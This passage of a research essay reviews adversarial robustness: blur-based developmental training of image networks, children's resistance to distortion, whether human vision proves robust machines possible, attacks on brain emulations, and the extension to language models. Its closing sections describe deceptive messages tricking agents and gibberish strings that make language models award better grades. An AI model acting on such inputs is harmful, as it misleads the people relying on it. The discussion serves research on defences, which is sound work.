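A network that can classify pictures with missing detail can still be fooled by false detail. Suppose a network adds a coarse cue and a fine cue, and labels a picture "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For a photograph of a cat, the coarse cue contributes 2 and the fine cue 3. Blurring removes the fine cue, leaving a total of 2, so the label is still "cat". If an attacker instead adds a faint pattern that changes the fine cue to −3, the total falls to −1 and the label becomes "dog". Training on blurred pictures teaches the network to classify them without the fine cue, but doesn't necessarily teach it to ignore that cue in sharp pictures.

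Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, measured both kinds of robustness. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, starting with all the pictures blurred. They reduced the blur in steps over the first 40 passes, while still mixing in some pictures at the earlier blur levels. They then attacked the network using projected gradient descent with a budget of 2 grey levels, about eight times Lu and colleagues' largest ℓ∞ budget. Lower figures in the table are better.

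| Training | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Blurred to sharp | 6.6% | 17.6% | 50.4% |
| Blurring the network's internal signals | 5.8% | 27.9% | 46.2% |
| MixUp (blending pairs of pictures) | 4.4% | 19.0% | 68.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 6.2% | 16.3% | 21.0% |

The blur schedule removed more than a quarter of the errors on corrupted pictures but barely reduced the attack's success. MixUp also reduced corruption errors, yet it made the network easier to attack. Blurring the internal signals increased corruption errors and made fewer attacks succeed. Corruption scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a network will resist attack.

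Adversarial training performed best on both measures. But in Lu and colleagues' comparison, the diet usually matched or beat it on corrupted images. The two groups used different images, networks and amounts of training, so either result could depend on those choices.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found a similar split in eight networks trained on ImageNet. They mixed sharp and blurred pictures throughout training, with no developmental schedule. In the "weak" version, 69% of the pictures were sharp, a share they estimated from how often objects are out of focus during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. In the "strong" version, sharp pictures and four levels of blur were equally common, to imitate how detail varies from the centre to the edge of vision.

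Training with blur improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of corruption. It also made the networks better at predicting activity in the early visual areas of people and monkeys. Against projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, however, networks trained with strong blur had only 19.6% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for standard networks. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, accuracy was 12.0% with strong blur, 7.1% with weak blur and 4.5% without blur. Weak blur, the more realistic of the two, therefore gave less protection, and Jang and Tong say all their blur-trained networks "remained susceptible".

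Against attacks with the same nominal ℓ∞ budget, Lu and colleagues' diet raised accuracy by 28 points, while strong blur raised it by 6. The contrast filter may explain some of the difference, because it also gave the most protection against attacks when Lu and colleagues trained networks with one filter at a time. But the diet and blur networks learned different categories from different pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

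### Whether the order matters

The hypothesis consists of two claims, one about the content of early experience and one about its order. Training a network on the same blurred and sharp pictures in random order tests the claim about order, but the results conflict.

Jang and Tong mixed blurred and sharp pictures throughout training because, they report, networks in their earlier work that progressed from blurred to sharp pictures soon lost the ability to recognise blurred ones. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, also got the best results from mixing and found little benefit in moving from blurred to sharp. Raj and colleagues avoided the forgetting by bringing back earlier levels of blur, but their schedule did only slightly better than blurring a random 20% of pictures throughout training, with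 a corruption error of 17.6% against 18.0%. The network trained with random blurring made fewer errors on clean pictures.

A network trained on the reversed schedule did much worse, with a corruption error of 36%. But it trained mostly on blurred pictures for the last 160 of its 200 passes and was then tested on sharp ones. That mismatch could explain the failure even if early experience plays no special role.

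Lu and colleagues found better evidence that the order of training matters. A network trained on the simulated ages in shuffled order chose by shape less often than one trained on them in their normal order. Both networks had the same range of filters, so the filters alone can't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues report this comparison only for shape preference, so it remains open whether order affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

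*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), presented at a computer-vision conference in June 2026, is the closest thing to a replication. Their networks learned without category labels, by matching different views of the same scene. During the first 30% of training, the pictures went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and the networks learned to treat neighbouring video frames as similar; ordinary training followed.

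One experiment used about 35,000 frames from a camera worn on the head of a single child from 6 to 32 months of age. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on top of each network. With one type of network, a ResNet, accuracy on new frames was 63.0% after the developmental schedule, 56.3% after a shuffled version and 54.9% after standard training. On corrupted frames, the normalised error score (lower is better) was 77.1 after the developmental schedule, 86.4 after the shuffled version and 85.7 after standard training.

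Cai and colleagues say that the shuffled version isolates the effect of order. Ordinary training followed in both cases, so the advantage can't come simply from finishing on sharp pictures. The benefit was less consistent on photographs from ImageNet, where standard training was more accurate on clean pictures for two of the four network types. Their ten test datasets include tests of corruption, silhouettes and depth, but no optimised attacks. The results support Lu and colleagues' claim that order can matter, but don't test the claim about adversarial robustness.

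### How much children have seen

Another possibility is that people are robust because they have seen so much. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on very large image collections had nearly closed the gap with people on distorted pictures. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann asked whether children need that much experience to become robust. If they did, young children should be much less robust than adults.

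Researchers tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and participants pointed to one of 16 categories. Some saw pictures in which up to 35% of the pixels had turned black or white, and others saw pictures with warped contours. Children aged 4 to 6 made more mistakes than adults even on clean pictures, mostly in a few categories such as clocks and knives. But relative to their accuracy on clean pictures, distortion hurt them hardly more than it hurt adults. The children also chose by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Even toddlers can recognise silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures, according to Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*.

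Huber and colleagues compared experience by estimating how many times a person's eyes fixate on something during waking life. If every fixation counts as a new picture, someone aged 13 to 15 has seen about 779 million. That is an overcount, because most of a child's fixations show nearly the same scene as the one before. Even so, the one network that matched this age group on distorted pictures had processed 7.2 billion during training. Two networks trained repeatedly on the same 1.3 million photographs had processed about as many pictures as the highest estimates for a child aged 4 to 6, but they were 15% to 30% less robust than those children.

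The amount of visual experience alone is therefore unlikely to explain children's robustness to distortion. The results fit a developmental diet, since the blurriest period is long over by the age of four, but they fit special wiring equally well. A child who learns quickly from few pictures might have had better pictures or a better learning system. Huber and colleagues also didn't test calculated changes, so their results don't show whether young children would resist an attack.

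### What would show that experience is enough

A convincing test would train an ordinary network on visual experience like a child's, with no attacked pictures. Experimenters would then run strong white-box attacks, adapted to that network, at a standard limit such as 4 grey levels. If the network stayed about as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network of the same design, experience would be sufficient for that degree of robustness, at least in that design. Repeating the test with other designs would show how much the result depended on wiring, and shuffling the training images would show whether their order was necessary.

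Results so far fall well short of this. Training on images like those a growing child sees can make networks rely on shape almost as much as people do, and can greatly reduce their errors on corrupted pictures. But the protection it gives against attacks is either small, as in Raj and colleagues' tests at a budget of 2 grey levels, or has been measured only at budgets below one grey level.

If a network failed the test, the hypothesis could still be true, because current training data only roughly matches what a child sees. Lu and colleagues used filtered still photographs with category labels, whereas a baby moves, reaches for things and watches the same objects from many angles. They acknowledge that their filters do not faithfully reproduce what infants see. A natural next step would be to combine the contrast filter with head-camera video, since Cai and colleagues' schedule left contrast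 out.

Even if a network trained this way passed, that would show only that such training can produce robustness, and people might get theirs from something else. Testing people who had cataract surgery late in childhood would be a more direct check. Experimenters could show them photographs with adversarial changes, along with copies containing random noise of the same size, and compare their answers with those of people who had normal early vision. If early blur protects people specifically against adversarial changes, the patients, who missed it, should have a larger disadvantage on the adversarial photographs than on the noisy ones. The two groups would need similar eyesight at the time of the test, and a difference could still come from the patients' months without patterned vision rather than from the missing blur. If there were no difference, early blur would be a less likely source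 of whatever robustness people have.

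## Whether human vision proves that robust machines can be built

People who hope to make machines robust by copying features of human vision usually rely on a simple argument:

1. People see robustly, in the sense that small calculated changes to a picture do not make them err.
2. A human brain is a physical system that does the same task as an image classifier.
3. Engineers could therefore build a system that does this task robustly.

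If the premises are true, human vision is an existence proof, a working example showing that robust machines are possible. Elsayed and colleagues point out that researchers used the same reasoning about object recognition. Before anyone had a working program, they expected one to be possible because brains recognise objects.

A person can show that she recognises objects by naming a few, so the premise of that earlier argument was easy to check. Robustness is much harder to check, because even after many correct answers, a change no one has tried might still cause a mistake.

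### Who has relied on the argument

Elsayed and colleagues wrote that if we knew conclusively that the brain resists a certain class of adversarial examples, a similar mechanism would be possible in machines. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* omits this condition and treats human vision as proof that robust machines can be built.

Guo and colleagues describe a "general belief" that copying the neural representations behind primate vision will make artificial systems robust. They doubt it because the monkey neurons they attacked were about as sensitive as units in existing robust networks, so copying those neurons one by one might bring no improvement. But their result doesn't refute the argument that human vision proves robust machines can be built, since people's robustness could come from how the brain combines its neurons' signals.

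Google DeepMind (2024) suggested that findings from its experiments with paired pictures could help researchers make vision models more robust by aligning them better with human visual representations. However, the same experiments had shown that altered pictures slightly bias people too.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan went furthest in practice by building a defence modelled on eye movements. In reply, Zhang and colleagues list biologically inspired processing among the ideas that earlier defences had tried without success. They accept that arguments from human vision can help build intuition, but call them "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". This is an objection to trusting a particular defence because it resembles the eye, and some other robust machine could still be possible.

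### How robust people would have to be

People resist image changes computed on standard networks, but this proves only that one system can resist changes computed on a very different one. Some networks already resist such changes to a degree. Human vision suggests that machines could do better, which would help wherever attackers have no access to the target.

Engineers have to assume that an attacker may get hold of the network, so human vision proves that they can build robust machines only if brains lack adversarial examples and aren't just hard to attack. The argument fails if it uses evidence from transfer attacks to conclude that machines could withstand an attacker with full access. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this mistake by referring to "a certain class" of adversarial examples. If people resist one class, machines could resist it too, but they might not resist others.

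### Whether a brain does the same task

An image classifier receives one still picture and must choose from a fixed list of categories. A person who is unsure what she sees can step closer, touch the object, wait for it to move or say that she doesn't know. Experimenters take away most of these options. If people's robustness in daily life depends on these options, human vision shows that robustness is possible for a robot that can move its camera, but not for a program that screens uploaded photographs and sees each one only once.

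Looking at an object again helps only if the errors differ from one view to the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made a model turtle with a surface pattern that caused a standard network to classify it as a rifle from most angles, so extra views would not have corrected the error.

Unlike most classifiers, brains are also noisy. The noise might protect them from adversarial examples, or it might only make those examples harder to find. Engineers can already use noise to protect classifiers through randomised smoothing, which may combine a thousand noisy predictions for each picture. A person who sees a picture for a fifth of a second has no time for a thousand separate looks, but her brain might average over many noisy neurons at once.

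Another difference is feedback. Elsayed and colleagues note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and suggest that feedback may help people recover from an error when they look longer.

These differences don't refute the argument, because engineers can build machines with movable cameras, noise, feedback and a "don't know" answer. But a robust machine might need all of these features, so human vision doesn't prove that a classifier without them can be robust.

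### No method and no price

Even if human vision did prove that robust machines can be built, engineers wouldn't learn from it how to build one or how much computation it would take. Bartoldson and colleagues think that matching people on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take as much computation as about three million of the fastest chips of 2024 could do in 25 years.

If people are as robust as this estimate assumes, and a brain becomes that robust by the age of 25 with far less computation, then machines need so much computation because of how they are trained, not because the task requires it. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures instead of more scale. But a child starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that process engineers would have to reproduce.

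Human vision also doesn't prove that a machine could get a perfect score on a robustness test. Attacks sometimes change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits, and a network that answered as people do would then be marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues propose that attacks should produce only pictures that still fit the original label, so that a machine with human-level robustness could pass the test.

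### What each view implies for machines

If people can withstand attacks even from someone with full access to their brains, researchers have a target and a good reason to study how the brain reaches it. They could add features of human vision to networks one at a time and attack each version with full access. One risk, raised by Elsayed and colleagues, is that more brain-like models could produce adversarial examples strong enough to fool people even after a long look.

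If people are fragile but hard to attack, a machine that matched human vision would share their weaknesses and be easier to attack. Its owner could keep the parameters secret and limit the number of queries, but anyone who stole the parameter file could get around both measures and test as many pictures as they liked in private.

Copying a network makes its weaknesses more serious because every copy shares them. Suppose an altered picture fools one person in a hundred, and three people with unrelated weaknesses vote on what it shows. The majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If three copies of one network vote on a picture that has already fooled a fourth copy, all three will be wrong. Voting protects a group of people only against weaknesses they don't share.

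Elsayed and colleagues wrote that if we knew adversarial examples can fool the brain, security researchers should perhaps stop concentrating on robust models and instead design systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not robust. For example, a car could check its camera's reading of a speed limit against a map and slow down if the two disagreed.

Even if human brains are fragile, robust machines could still be possible. Our ancestors had to see through camouflage, but they never faced attacks computed from the gradients of their own visual systems, so evolution had little chance to select for resistance to them. Engineers can train a network directly against such attacks. Machines already multiply numbers far more reliably than people do, and they might also come to resist adversarial attacks better than people do.

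### An exact copy of a brain

The two views differ most clearly about a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular brain. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, but the idea helps separate robustness from lack of access. An exact emulation would see just as the original person does, and anyone with the file could inspect every connection.

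An attacker who had the file of a brain emulation would face almost none of the obstacles that make a person hard to attack. They could estimate gradients through the simulated connections, reset the emulation before each picture, hold the simulated noise constant, and run as many copies as their computers allowed.

If human brains are robust, someone attacking an emulation of a person's brain would still find no small change that fooled it. If brains are only hard to attack, the attacker would find errors that the person had always been prone to. In that case, the emulation would be much easier to fool in practice than the person, even though both saw identically.

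Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the risks of emulation to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. They argue that developing the technology openly would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if computers are unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour openness. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg warned that emulations could lack privacy, and that others could copy, edit or instantly erase them.

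An attacker who can edit a brain emulation doesn't need altered pictures. Such pictures would matter if the target ran on a well-guarded computer but the attacker had a stolen or published copy of the emulation. The attacker could perfect a picture on that copy and then show it to the target's camera. Securing the target's computer would not prevent this, so if brains have hidden weaknesses, that is a reason not to publish brain scans.

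Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. But that lack of understanding wouldn't protect against this kind of attack, because an attacker needs the strengths of the connections to compute a gradient but doesn't need to know what the connections do.

The person whose brain was emulated would be at risk too. The emulation would be a far better surrogate for her than any network used in the experiments so far, though it would become less accurate as she learned and aged. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein imagines an AI system that generates live video, audio and text aimed at his particular brain. An attacker could test this material on an emulation of him before using it on him.

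### From pictures to language models

People who argue that human vision proves robust machines can be built often combine three goals. The first is to keep a classifier's answers steady under small changes to a picture. The second is to make it sort pictures into categories as people do. The third is to make language models behave reliably under attack, along with agents that use them to take actions such as sending email.

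Reznik and colleagues found with their controversial images that a network can resist small changes without sorting pictures as people do. A network can also have human-like features and still be fooled by small changes. The gradients of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network contained shapes that people recognise, but Zhang and colleagues still fooled it on most pictures. They report that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had human-like features but could be fooled by small changes.

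When the argument is applied to language models and agents, its premise that people are robust is false. An attacker usually writes a whole message instead of making small changes to an existing one, and even a small change, such as adding the word "not", can reverse a message's meaning. The right response is often an action, such as refusing to reveal a password, and people frequently get this wrong. Fraudsters talk them into giving up passwords with ordinary emails, without access to their brains. So human behaviour does not prove that a system can withstand every deceptive message.

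Evidence about vision applies most directly to language models that accept pictures. Zhang and colleagues note that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's use of several resolutions also helps create altered pictures that fool models such as GPT-4. More robust vision should protect a model against some of these pictures, but it would not help against a picture of a harmful instruction in plain letters, which the model would read correctly.

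Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. They warn that alignment may be even harder because it requires AI systems to behave well across an enormous range of images and text. They expect language models to accept far too many inputs, much as image classifiers do. For any given next word, exponentially many strings of gibberish would probably lead a model to predict it confidently. They cite Yamamura and Ganguli, who used such strings to make language models award better grades.

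A human teacher would presumably not raise a grade because of that gibberish. This is another weak existence proof, because it shows only that people can ignore nonsense computed using a different system. Nobody knows how a teacher would respond to text computed using an accurate model of how she reads.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that researchers begin studying this by attacking people and machines with mathematics questions, whose right answers don't depend on human judgment. Experimenters could use a language model to find rewordings that keep the answer the same but make the model err, then give people both these and random rewordings. If people made more mistakes on the rewordings that fooled the model than on the random ones, they would share some of the model's weaknesses in language.

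Bartoldson and colleagues write that making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible, since nobody has a strong defence even for the image dataset CIFAR-10. They may be right about the models, but an agent's designers can also limit the harm a fooled model can do. For example, if an agent has no access to a bank account, no message can trick it into paying a thief.
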